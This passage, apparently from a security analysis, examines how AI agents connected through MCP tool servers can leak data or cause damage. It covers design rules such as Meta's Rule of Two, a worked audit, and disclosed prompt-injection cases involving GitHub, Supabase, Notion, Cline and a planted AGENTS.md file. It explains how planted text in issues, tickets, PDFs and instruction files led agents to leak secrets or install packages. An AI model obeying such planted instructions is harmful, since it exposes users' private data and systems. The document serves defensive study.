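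Restrictions can limit a command line to a less dangerous combination of access, but only if they cover both files and the network. According to Anthropic, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as login keys if the network isn't isolated, and could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access if files aren't.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a design rule that covers damage as well as theft. It drew on the trifecta and on a 2019 rule from the Chromium browser project. As Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, reports, Chromium's developers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

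- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three and can't be split into separate sessions with fresh contexts, the agent shouldn't act on its own. Meta requires at least human approval or another reliable check. One of its examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information. To stay within the rule, the assistant asks the user to confirm every booking or payment and doesn't open web addresses it has constructed itself. A research assistant can browse freely in a sandbox without the user's logins, and an internal coding agent can change production systems if a filter keeps out text from untrusted authors.

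Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta doesn't cover harmful changes. That gap has become more important as agents gain more tools that can make changes. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of 177,436 tools, which found that the share able to modify an external environment rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

But Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state. That pair can do harm without access to private data, for example if planted text leads an agent to delete something. Willison wrote that an exception for the pair would fix the problem but make the rule less simple.

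Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. An agent without that property may write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. On this reading, a single tool that can delete production records gives an agent two of the three properties, because it reaches a sensitive system and changes state. Adding a source of untrusted text gives the agent the third, even if it can read nothing private. Someone who counts tools or reads their labels could easily conclude, wrongly, that such an agent satisfies the rule. The result also depends on what counts as sensitive, which the rule leaves to the developer.

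The agent's own memory is another difficult case, and mbgsec asks whether "change state" includes it. It probably should whenever later sessions read that memory, because a browsing agent with no sensitive access could save planted text that an agent with such access later reads. A new session starts with a fresh context only if nothing untrusted carries over.

Meta allows an agent to change its set of properties during a session. For example, it might browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any text planted on the web pages it read would still be in its context, so it would also have to lose the ability to change those systems. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that designs that follow it can still fail, for instance if a user approves a warning without reading it.

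### A worked example with three servers

The following configuration is invented. A support engineer at a software company uses an agent to investigate errors that customers report. The engineer has connected three servers, all of them honest:

- a code-hosting server whose token can read and change 40 repositories, of which 32 are private and 8 are public
- a database server whose account can read and change 60 tables, including one with messages from customers
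- a web server that can search the web and fetch any page

An audit first labels each tool by its effect. It treats all the tables as private.

| Server | Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Read file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Code | Read issue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Code | Post comment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Save file | No | No | Yes | Yes |
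| Database | List tables | Yes | No | No | No |
| Database | Run query | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Web | Search | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web | Fetch page | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The two code tools with write access count as outbound because they can publish text in the public repositories. The query tool counts as a source of untrusted content because customers write some of the rows it returns.

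Together, the servers have every capability in the table. Four tools read private data and four can send data out, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs that could form an exfiltration path. Four of these pairs are within the code server, and the other 12 span two servers. Someone who reviewed each server separately would find a problem with the code server but see no way for data to leave through the database server and no private data on the web server.

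The audit then covers two changes. The first replaces the code server's token with one that can only read two private repositories, and the second disconnects the web server.

| What the agent has | As connected | Token narrowed | Web server removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private repositories it can read | 32 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| Repositories it can change | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tables it can read | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
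| Tables it can change | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Working outbound tools | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs that could move private data out | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Either change halves the number of pairs, but neither alone stops data from leaving. If the engineer only narrows the token, the contents of all 60 tables can still leave through a web request. If the engineer only removes the web server, the same data and the contents of 32 private repositories can leave in a comment on a public repository. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much data is at risk, and the audit needs to count repositories and tables as well.

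Both changes together remove the lethal trifecta, but the agent still has all three of Meta's properties. It reads customers' messages, can access sensitive tables, and can change them. A planted message could no longer lead the agent to send data out through these tools, but it could still lead it to alter or delete any of the 60 tables. If the investigation needs only four tables, a third change would prevent this by giving the agent a database account that can read only those four and write to none.

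Fixed rules about combinations would work less well here if they were based on tool names. A policy in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* forbids an agent from having both database read access and permission to send external email or web requests, and removes the external permission if the agent has both. Applied literally to the original configuration, it would remove the web tools but leave the comment tool, which can also publish data. MCPShield's composition policy could cover this case because it specifies, for every ordered pair of tools, whether one may follow the other. Eight tools make 64 such pairs, and the policy would have to deny the 16 in which a sending tool follows a private read. The engineer could still search the web before opening the database, but not afterwards.

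After the three changes, the agent can no longer look up an error message online or post its findings, so the engineer has to do both. Putting the code server in read-only mode would also have removed its two outbound tools, without requiring a new token. Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users turn on GitHub's version of that mode.

The 16 pairs were possible paths, and an agent might never follow any of them. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) makes a related distinction when it measures attacks. It counts a protected-data transfer only if there is evidence linking the protected data to the tools that ran and to the destination, and it classes a call to an unauthorized destination without that link as a hijack attempt. A count of zero pairs would not rule out every route, because the audit looked only at tools. If the host loads images or previews links in the agent's answers,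 that feature is another outbound channel, and the engineer would have to turn it off too.

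## Which combinations were involved in the publicly disclosed incidents?

The paths in that example are hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated similar ones in widely used products. Five cases between May 2025 and October 2026 are well documented. Three of them, involving GitHub, Supabase and Notion, were demonstrations by researchers. The fourth, involving the coding tool Cline, ended in an unauthorized software release. In the fifth, a security firm found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer and stopped the agent before it ran any of the attacker's code.

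In all five incidents, the agents used legitimate tools with permissions that someone had given them. None depended on a malicious tool server, unlike the postmark-mcp incident, in which the publisher of an email package changed it to harm its users.

### GitHub's tool server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, connected to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository, and the researchers planted their text in such an issue. The user then made the ordinary request that the agent look at the open issues.

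The agent read the planted issue, then the private repositories, and then opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained details of the user's private repositories, a plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so the leak harmed nobody.

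One server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak at several points. But Invariant Labs note that many users allow calls permanently and stop watching them.

Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. GitHub's current default toolsets still give a user with a broad token much the same combination of access.

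Invariant Labs propose a rule that limits each session to one repository. A program between the agent and the server blocks any call that names a different repository than an earlier call did. In the demonstration, the rule would have stopped the agent when it moved from the public repository to a private one. It would also block legitimate work that spans repositories, such as updating a library together with the application that uses it. The rule covers only the tools it lists, so a tool from another server could still send the data out.

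Invariant Labs, which sells the software that enforces this rule, argues that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid for agents. That may be true of an agent with many different jobs, but a token limited to the public repository would have been enough for the request in the demonstration.

### Supabase's database server

Supabase provides databases for app developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security firm General Analysis in which a developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list recent support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's tool server, whose credential is exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user can see.

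Customers write the tickets, so an attacker can plant text in one. The agent then reads a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, and adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

The agent could leak data by inserting a row, without an email or web tool, because the company's own application shows customers part of the database. Auditors who only labelled the query tool "write" would miss the leak, because the tool's description doesn't show who can read each table.

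Supabase replied in September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), stating that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It denied that MCP bypasses row-level security but acknowledged that the server in this scenario ran with higher privileges. The two accounts are compatible because the row-level security rules were in force but the credential was exempt from them, so they did not protect the private table. Ma and colleagues measured this kind of excess authority across public database servers.

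Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any instructions inside them, tested this on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase's main advice now is to connect agents to a development database or anonymized records, never directly to production data. The company admits that many of its users build apps alone with AI tools and have no separate development database.

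For those who connect an agent anyway, Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which the user has to turn on. It runs queries as a database user that can't write and disables the server's other tools for making changes. Willison points out that this removes the attacker's way of getting the data back. The protection works only while the agent has no other way to send data out, and adding a tool server with web access to the same session would provide one. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because the agent can read private data and reveal it in an answer.

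### Notion's agents

Notion, a workplace app for documents and databases, introduced autonomous agents in September 2025. A day later, Willison described a demonstration by Abi Raghuram of the security firm CodeIntegrity in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, could read a private list of clients and the revenue from each. The planted text was white on a white background in a PDF, so a person opening the file wouldn't have seen it. The PDF looked like a customer report (The Decoder, 2025).

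The agent leaked the client data through Notion's web search tool, which could also fetch specific web addresses. It requested an address that pointed to the researchers' server and contained the data. The tool was built into Notion, so a company could have had all three parts of the trifecta without connecting any third-party server.

The Decoder added Notion's response on 22 September and reported that the company had upgraded its protection against prompt injection. Notion's help pages list abuse of the web search tool as a possible attack and describe prompt injection as an industry-wide problem. Better scanning of PDFs would cover only one entry point, since CodeIntegrity warned that connections to GitHub, Gmail and Jira could also bring in planted text.

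The security writer Schneier writes in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that combining these three capabilities is "basically the point of AI agents". An agent that can't read the client list or look anything up is much less useful to a sales team. However, Notion could keep web search while preventing the agent from composing its own URLs.

Such a restriction is hard to get right. Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent this kind of leak, and the design impressed Willison. But by August 2026 he had reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

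### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a Claude-based agent to sort issues filed on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness, writes in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the agent could also edit files and use the web.

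The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. However, the sorting job shared a cache (files that GitHub's automated jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who got the agent to run code could plant files in the cache, wait for the publishing job to load them, and take that job's publishing credentials.

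Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all of them.

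On 17 February someone used the remaining npm token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Cline reports that the 17 February version contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data. The AI Incident Database lists that version's release as an incident that allegedly harmed Cline, the program's users and software developers.

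The damage could have been much worse, because the credentials for publishing nightly versions could also publish production versions, including the code editor extension. Cline had recently announced five million installs. It checked its releases on every channel and found no other unauthorized version.

The attacker probably got the token through the agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in, though he also says the route is unclear. The case is therefore firm evidence that the set-up was dangerous and that someone misused an exposed token, but weaker evidence that prompt injection caused the release.

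Cline first told Khan that its approval rules for production releases had reduced the exposure. Those rules did not stop the release on 17 February, because anyone holding the npm token could bypass them and publish. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and no longer uses the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also tests that old credentials no longer work. Any future agent for this work will be read-only and have no shell access. In Cline's view, giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

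### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

When a coding agent starts in a folder, it looks for an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, where developers explain how to work on the project. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the firm's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how it had got there.

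The agent could run commands on the user's computer, and the instruction file was the untrusted content. Forever Security found that the file made the agent rewrite its configuration, after which the agent could install malware or hand over its login token. Tool servers and approval rules are usually set in a coding agent's configuration, so one successful change could give later sessions tools that the user never chose.

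The file and the malicious package in this case were real, but Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran. The firm then demonstrated the attack by running the customer's file with OpenAI's Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and reproduced it on Claude Code. It also showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click.

David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security couldn't determine where the file came from, so the firm hasn't established that a web page put it there. In its subtitle, the firm claims that attackers drop instructions into people's folders from the web, which goes further than its evidence. It also gives two different versions of one statistic. In the summary for managers, it says employees use these assistants in half of the companies it measured, while in the technical part it says about half of customers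 run an agent inside the Downloads folder. Only the second figure would measure exposure to this attack.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow these files. That seems too strong, since a host could ask the user before it obeys an instruction file in an unfamiliar folder or lets the agent change its own configuration. David advises users never to start an agent in the Downloads folder and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

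This case may also be harder to solve by improving the model. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page or a support ticket, where they don't belong, but an instruction file is where the agent is supposed to find them.

### Other cases from 2026

Some agents have run unknown code without any planted instruction. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a study of llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI models to read. Of the 8,265 files the researchers found, 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them.

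Within an hour, the researchers had a response from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. According to the records, coding agents including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes had started installations. The researchers' test ran on real corporate networks. The agents had network access and could execute code, and the untrusted content was documentation that pointed to names anyone could claim. A filter that looks for malicious instructions might not flag such a file.

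Unwanted instructions can also come from a service that an agent uses. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had sent agents prompts asking for local data and for their operating instructions. The company described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop sending them. A list of trusted addresses that included the provider would give little protection against such prompts.

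Other problems are ordinary programming mistakes in the tool servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found server-side request forgery in MCP servers from several organizations. This flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses that the outsider can't reach directly. Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city could all fix it, and did, because the fault was in their own code. The server used in the GitHub leak, by contrast, was working correctly.

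### Which limits would have stopped the losses?

The disclosed cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often such attacks happen or which combination causes the most harm. Researchers tend to study popular products and publish the attacks that work. Several of the firms that published these reports sell protection against the problem they describe. Real attackers have reason to stay quiet, and their thefts may leave little trace because the agent's credentials are valid. Supabase's statement that no customer had reported a leak is therefore only partly reassuring.

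The GitHub, Notion and Cline demonstrations also used models from 2025. Khan's test succeeded on every attempt against Claude Opus 4.5, but current models resist planted text much better. The same attacks might well fail today, although the permissions that made them possible are still common.

The table shows whether each of three changes would have prevented the loss, or attempted loss, in each of the five main cases. The answers are inferences from the published accounts.

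| Case | Narrower credential | Closed channel | Separate session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Yes, with a token for the public repository only | Yes, without tools that can publish | Only if the session that reads public issues can't open private repositories |
| Supabase | Yes, with an account that can't read the table of tokens | Yes, with a read-only account and no other outbound tool | Only if the session that reads tickets can't read the table of tokens |
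| Notion | Partly, by protecting whatever pages it excludes | Yes, if the agent can't write its own web addresses | Yes, if the session that reads the PDF can't open the client list |
| Cline | Partly, with a token that can publish only a separate nightly package | Yes, without tools that run commands or write files | No, because the two jobs were already separate |
| Instruction file | No, because the agent could run code as the user | Yes, if the agent can't install new packages or change its configuration | Only if the agent starts in a folder without the file |

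Closing a channel would have prevented all five incidents, which supports Willison's view that the outbound channel is generally the easiest part to remove. But the channels in the table are easier to recognize in hindsight. They were a pull request, a database row, a web search, a command line and a configuration file, and only the command line is an obvious danger. Someone who tried to block "network access" before these reports appeared might have left the pull request and the database row open.

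A narrower credential works best when the task is small and known in advance. An agent that lists the issues in one public repository needs access only to that repository, and one that lists support tickets needs access only to the tickets. The right limit is harder to choose for Notion because the customer wants an agent that can work across the whole workspace. In the Cline case, the agent's GitHub token was already narrow, but a different job's credentials gave more access than they needed to, and a review of the agent alone would not have covered them.

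Starting a new session gives little protection if it has the same access. In the GitHub demonstration, the user could have opened a new session only to read the public issues, and the token would still have given access to every private repository. Cline's two jobs had different permissions, but they shared a cache, so they were not isolated from each other.

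## Can a tool server's description of itself be trusted?

The audit in the three-server example labelled each tool by what it actually does, which was possible because the example assumed honest servers. A real auditor or host usually has to start from the developer's description of the tool and any annotations. MCP has no built-in way to check either against the code.

### Four hints and their defaults

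Since March 2025 the specification has had four optional true-or-false annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. The table is based on the Model Context Protocol maintainers' March 2026 post on annotations.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool |
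| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Show a warning before a destructive call |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside entities? | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations can change and delete things, isn't safe to call repeatedly, and reaches the outside world. Many servers have no annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. Even the MCP project's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted olaservo's (2026) *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, which annotated the rest.

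The four hints correspond poorly to the capabilities that matter for data theft. None of them indicates whether a tool reads private data, and openWorldHint doesn't distinguish taking in untrusted content from sending data out. A tool that fetches web pages can accurately be labelled read-only because it changes nothing, but its requests can also send data out. A host that skipped confirmation for every read-only tool would therefore skip it for requests like the one that leaked the client list in the Notion demonstration.

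Honest developers can also disagree about openWorldHint. "External" could mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs. The maintainers advise treating whatever a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content.

### What an unverifiable hint is worth

Hosts may rely on annotations only from servers they trust, but each host decides which servers those are. According to the March post, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted. A server's own statement of its identity is no basis for this decision, because nobody verifies it. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers limits use of that statement to display, logging and debugging.

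The maintainers argued about this when they first reviewed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with an untrusted flag. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The maintainers settled on calling all annotations hints, making distrust the default, and letting each host decide how much weight to give them.

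Hosmer's position is stronger than it may look, because the defaults assume the worst on all four questions. In a host that applies them strictly, an annotation can only make the host less careful. If such a host ignores an unknown server's annotations, it loses some convenience but is no less safe. An unknown server's annotation that warns of risk adds protection only in hosts that don't apply the defaults.

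The March post describes several uses for hints from servers that a host trusts. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the host can list what the agent is about to delete and ask for confirmation. A company can base its policies on annotations from its own internal servers and treat those from a server found on the internet as information only. A policy engine can combine hints with other signals, for example to block open-world tools once a session has read private data. Much of this was still unused in March 2026, when no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts.

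The post also describes the limits of annotations. They don't make a model resist prompt injection, and a tool that a server labels read-only can still delete the user's files. Only network controls or a sandbox can guarantee that a tool can't send data out. An annotation on one tool can't show how risky that tool becomes in combination with others.

The maintainers also list questions for anyone who proposes a new annotation. One is whether the annotation would change how a host behaves, which the maintainer Jonathan Hefner had raised as an objection to an early draft. Another is whether the proposal's value depends on the annotation being true. If so, the maintainers think the proposal belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime, where software can enforce it.

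### Proposals for sensitivity and trust labels

The proposal most relevant to data theft is SEP-1913 (Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913), "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It grew out of gaps the two companies found while running MCP in production. A November 2025 summary in the discussion of the related SEP-1862 lists labels for sensitive data, private data, open-world sources and malicious activity, along with a record of where data came from. The labels would apply to requests and results as well as to tools, and each item in a list of search results could have its own. Sensitivity labels would persist as data moved through the session.

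In the GitHub demonstration, the server could have applied such labels to private repositories and to issues from strangers, because GitHub can identify both. The host could then have required approval before the agent opened a pull request in the public repository. This would have worked because the server was trustworthy and the attacker was an outsider who could only write an issue, but a malicious server could omit the labels.

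SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces, and three smaller proposals would each add one hint (unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint). None of them has reached the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. It sets up an interest group to study them, but the group can only make recommendations. kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python kit for SEP-1913 to the project in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, but it was still awaiting acceptance that month.

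The July 2026 changelog for the Model Context Protocol lists no new tool annotations. The maintainers had planned the next release for December 2026, but in their 16 November roadmap they moved the target to 30 March 2027. Until then, developers can put their own labels in a general metadata field. This suits a company that runs both the server and the host, but other hosts won't recognize the labels.

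### When the description and the code disagree

Annotations answer only four yes-or-no questions, and a model chooses its tools mainly by their names and text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, published the most detailed study of whether that text is accurate. Their definition compares what a tool's description leads a reader to expect with what its code does. If F stands for the tool's function and E for its effects on the environment, a tool is inconsistent when:

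F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊈ E(disclosed)

A tool's function must match its description exactly, so claiming too much and claiming too little are both mismatches. An effect is a mismatch only if the description doesn't disclose it. Writing an undisclosed temporary file therefore makes a tool inconsistent, but it can disclose that it writes one, never do so, and still be consistent. The definition applies regardless of the developer's intentions.

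Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types. Four concern the tool's function and three concern undeclared side effects. The examples are theirs.

| Type | Group | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
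| Misclaimed functionality | Function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Function | Process local files | Searches files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Side effect | Search local files by name | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| State mutation | Side effect | Search local files by name | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leakage | Side effect | Search local files by name | Uploads the search query |

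A description that matches the tool's code isn't necessarily safe. In an attack known as tool poisoning, someone puts instructions to the model into the description. Shi and colleagues treat poisoning as a separate problem because the description could still be accurate about the code.

### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to look for these mismatches without running any tools. It finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts its name, input schema and text. It then collects the function that handles calls to the tool and follows that function's calls to others in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file changes and reads of environment variables, along with any hard-coded inputs.

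Three levels seem to be enough for most tools. The researchers measured call chains that ended within two levels in about 85% of the tools. At the third level, only 4.7% of the remaining calls led to more of the project's own code.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code twice, once with a prompt to confirm that they match and once with a prompt to find a mismatch. If the two answers differ, even if only about the type of mismatch, the model gets a third prompt to weigh both explanations and decide.

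A model asked to review a tool server with a single question is likely to lean toward the answer the question suggests. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the confirming prompt alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The searching prompt caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure caught 97.5%, with 4% of its alarms false, and needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

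### How common the mismatches are

DCIChecker found 1,907 inconsistent tools (9.93%) among the 19,200 it checked from 2,214 servers written in Python. That total includes 2,170 tools with no description to compare. Among the 17,030 that had one, 11.2% were inconsistent. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. The researchers chose the 400 hand-checked tools from DCIChecker's results, 200 it had judged consistent and 200 inconsistent. Five of the 200 judged consistent were in fact inconsistent. At that 2.5% rate, DCIChecker would have missed nearly 380 inconsistent tools among the roughly 15,100 it judged consistent. Allowing for false alarms as well, about 13% of the tools with descriptions would be inconsistent, and DCIChecker would have caught about 83% of them, not 97.5%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only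 five missed cases.

Most mismatches are not dangerous in themselves. Overclaimed functionality was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, and often means only that the tool can't do what the agent needs. One tool described as giving local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates instead. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools. That figure is a minimum because the researchers counted each case only under its main type. Five of the eight cases they describe in detail combine a wrong function with an undeclared effect.

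Overclaiming is more serious when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange, and its description says the user must approve each order in a confirmation prompt, but the code sends the order without asking. The developer may have had the host's approval dialog in mind, but MCP recommends such a dialog without requiring it. Another tool's description says it runs database queries "safely", but the tool runs whatever SQL it receives without checks and saves the changes.

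The most important case for permission scoping is a tool described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" whose code uploads the file to an external service. Shi and colleagues read the description as a claim that the conversion happens locally. "Local" could refer only to where the file is, but the upload is undisclosed on either reading. An auditor relying on the description would record that the tool reads private data and has no outbound channel, even though every use sends a whole document to another company. Private data can leave this way without an attacker or planted text.

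About 8% of the servers (183) have three or more inconsistent tools, and together they account for 60% of all cases. Removing or fixing a few hundred servers would therefore solve much of the problem in this sample. But the sample covers only Python servers, which make up nearly 40% of working servers, and it doesn't weight servers by how many people use them.

### What other scanners caught

Shi and colleagues also tested five other tools on the 197 confirmed mismatches among the 400 real tools and on 280 artificial mismatches, 40 of each type.

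| Scanner | Built to find | Real mismatches caught (of 197) | Artificial mismatches caught (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Mismatches between description and code | 192 | 263 |
| MCPDiff (reimplemented) | Undocumented functions | 90 | 112 |
| Agent Scan | Security risks in agents and MCP servers | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | Common security problems in Python code | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | Security risks in MCP servers | 21 | 8 |
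| Semgrep | Code patterns in many languages | 5 | 12 |

Of these scanners, only DCIChecker and MCPDiff were designed to check whether a tool's description is accurate. Semgrep and Bandit examine code for insecure patterns, and a tool that uploads a file over a secure connection may contain none. The low counts show that a clean result from any of the others is weak evidence of an accurate description, even if the scanner does its own job well.

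The comparison on real tools also favours DCIChecker. It had flagged 192 of the 197 mismatches before the researchers checked them, so mismatches that only another scanner would have found were unlikely to be included. The artificial set is a fairer test in this respect, although the researchers built it around their own seven types. The table counts only mismatches caught, so a scanner that flagged every tool would get a perfect score.

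Bandit did well on one type, the artificial data leaks. It flagged 31 of the 40, probably because leaks involve network calls and other operations it already checks for. Such an alert points an auditor to the right line of code but doesn't show whether the developer disclosed what the line does.

### The earlier MCPDiff study

MCPDiff comes from an earlier and larger study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which examined 10,240 servers in February. The program uses a language model to list the features in each server's code and those in its documentation, then measures how many of the code's features the documentation covers.

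Documentation and code matched fully for 5,303 servers and at least 80% for another 3,544. The match was between 40% and 80% for 1,079 servers and below 40% for 314. The last two groups, which Li and colleagues treat as a security concern, make up 13.6% of the total.

That figure and the 35% from Shi and colleagues measure different things. A server with 50 tools, one of them misdescribed, counts towards the 35%, but MCPDiff could still rate it a near-complete match. MCPDiff also doesn't count overclaimed features, the most common mismatch in the later study. A server can do well on one comparison and badly on the other partly because MCPDiff reads README files and manifests, which people consult when they choose a server, while DCIChecker reads the tool descriptions that the model receives.

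Li and colleagues describe three cases in which the documentation didn't match the code. The documentation for longport-mcp, a server for a stock-trading service, left out the functions for placing and cancelling orders. The documentation for zerops-mcp described read-only GitHub access, but the server contained a function that changes user information. A development framework called mcpx-py had an undocumented function that can stop any process on the machine. MCPDiff starts from functions that no other function in the code calls. These aren't necessarily tools, so some of what it finds may be code that an agent can't reach.

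Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. The two worst groups included 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub and 24% of the 86 servers with 1,000 to 9,999 stars, although very few of these 86 were in the worst group. Larger projects have more functions to document, which may explain part of the difference. Accuracy also varied by marketplace, with the two worst groups making up 22% of the servers from mcpmarket but only 11% of those from MCP World.

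### Careless documentation

Neither study establishes why a description is wrong. The cause matters because a correction that helps a careless developer does nothing to stop a dishonest one.

Much of the evidence suggests that inaccurate descriptions result from carelessness. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 servers and found a "code-first, description-last" pattern. They counted 3,449 cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for an input, 931 of undeclared behaviour, 773 in which the description omitted side effects, and 572 in which it described behaviour that didn't exist.

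The Python development kit contributes to the problem because, when a developer doesn't write a description for a tool, it uses the comment at the top of the function, which may have been written for other programmers. If there is no comment, the model gets no description. Shi and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the 2,170 tools without one. They also found that on servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of the mismatches were of the server's most common type, which fits a developer repeating the same habit or template.

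Developers also have a reason to overclaim. When Wang and colleagues had a model choose between servers with equivalent code, the one whose description met their quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Their standard rewards accuracy, but the model couldn't see the code to check whether a description was accurate, so a confident false one might do just as well. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and current models may respond less strongly to wording.

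### Behaviour that depends on the inputs

Some tools are hard to describe accurately because what they do depends on the inputs to each call. A tool that runs SQL, for example, can look up one row or delete a table. The developer may have described such a tool well.

An annotation applies to the whole tool, so it has to cover every possible call. If the developer marks the SQL tool as destructive, the host may ask for confirmation even before harmless lookups, and users may learn to approve without reading. A read-only label would be false, even if most calls are lookups. Splitting the tool into one for lookups and one for changes would allow accurate labels, provided the lookup tool's code refuses changes. GitHub did the opposite when it merged its issue tools.

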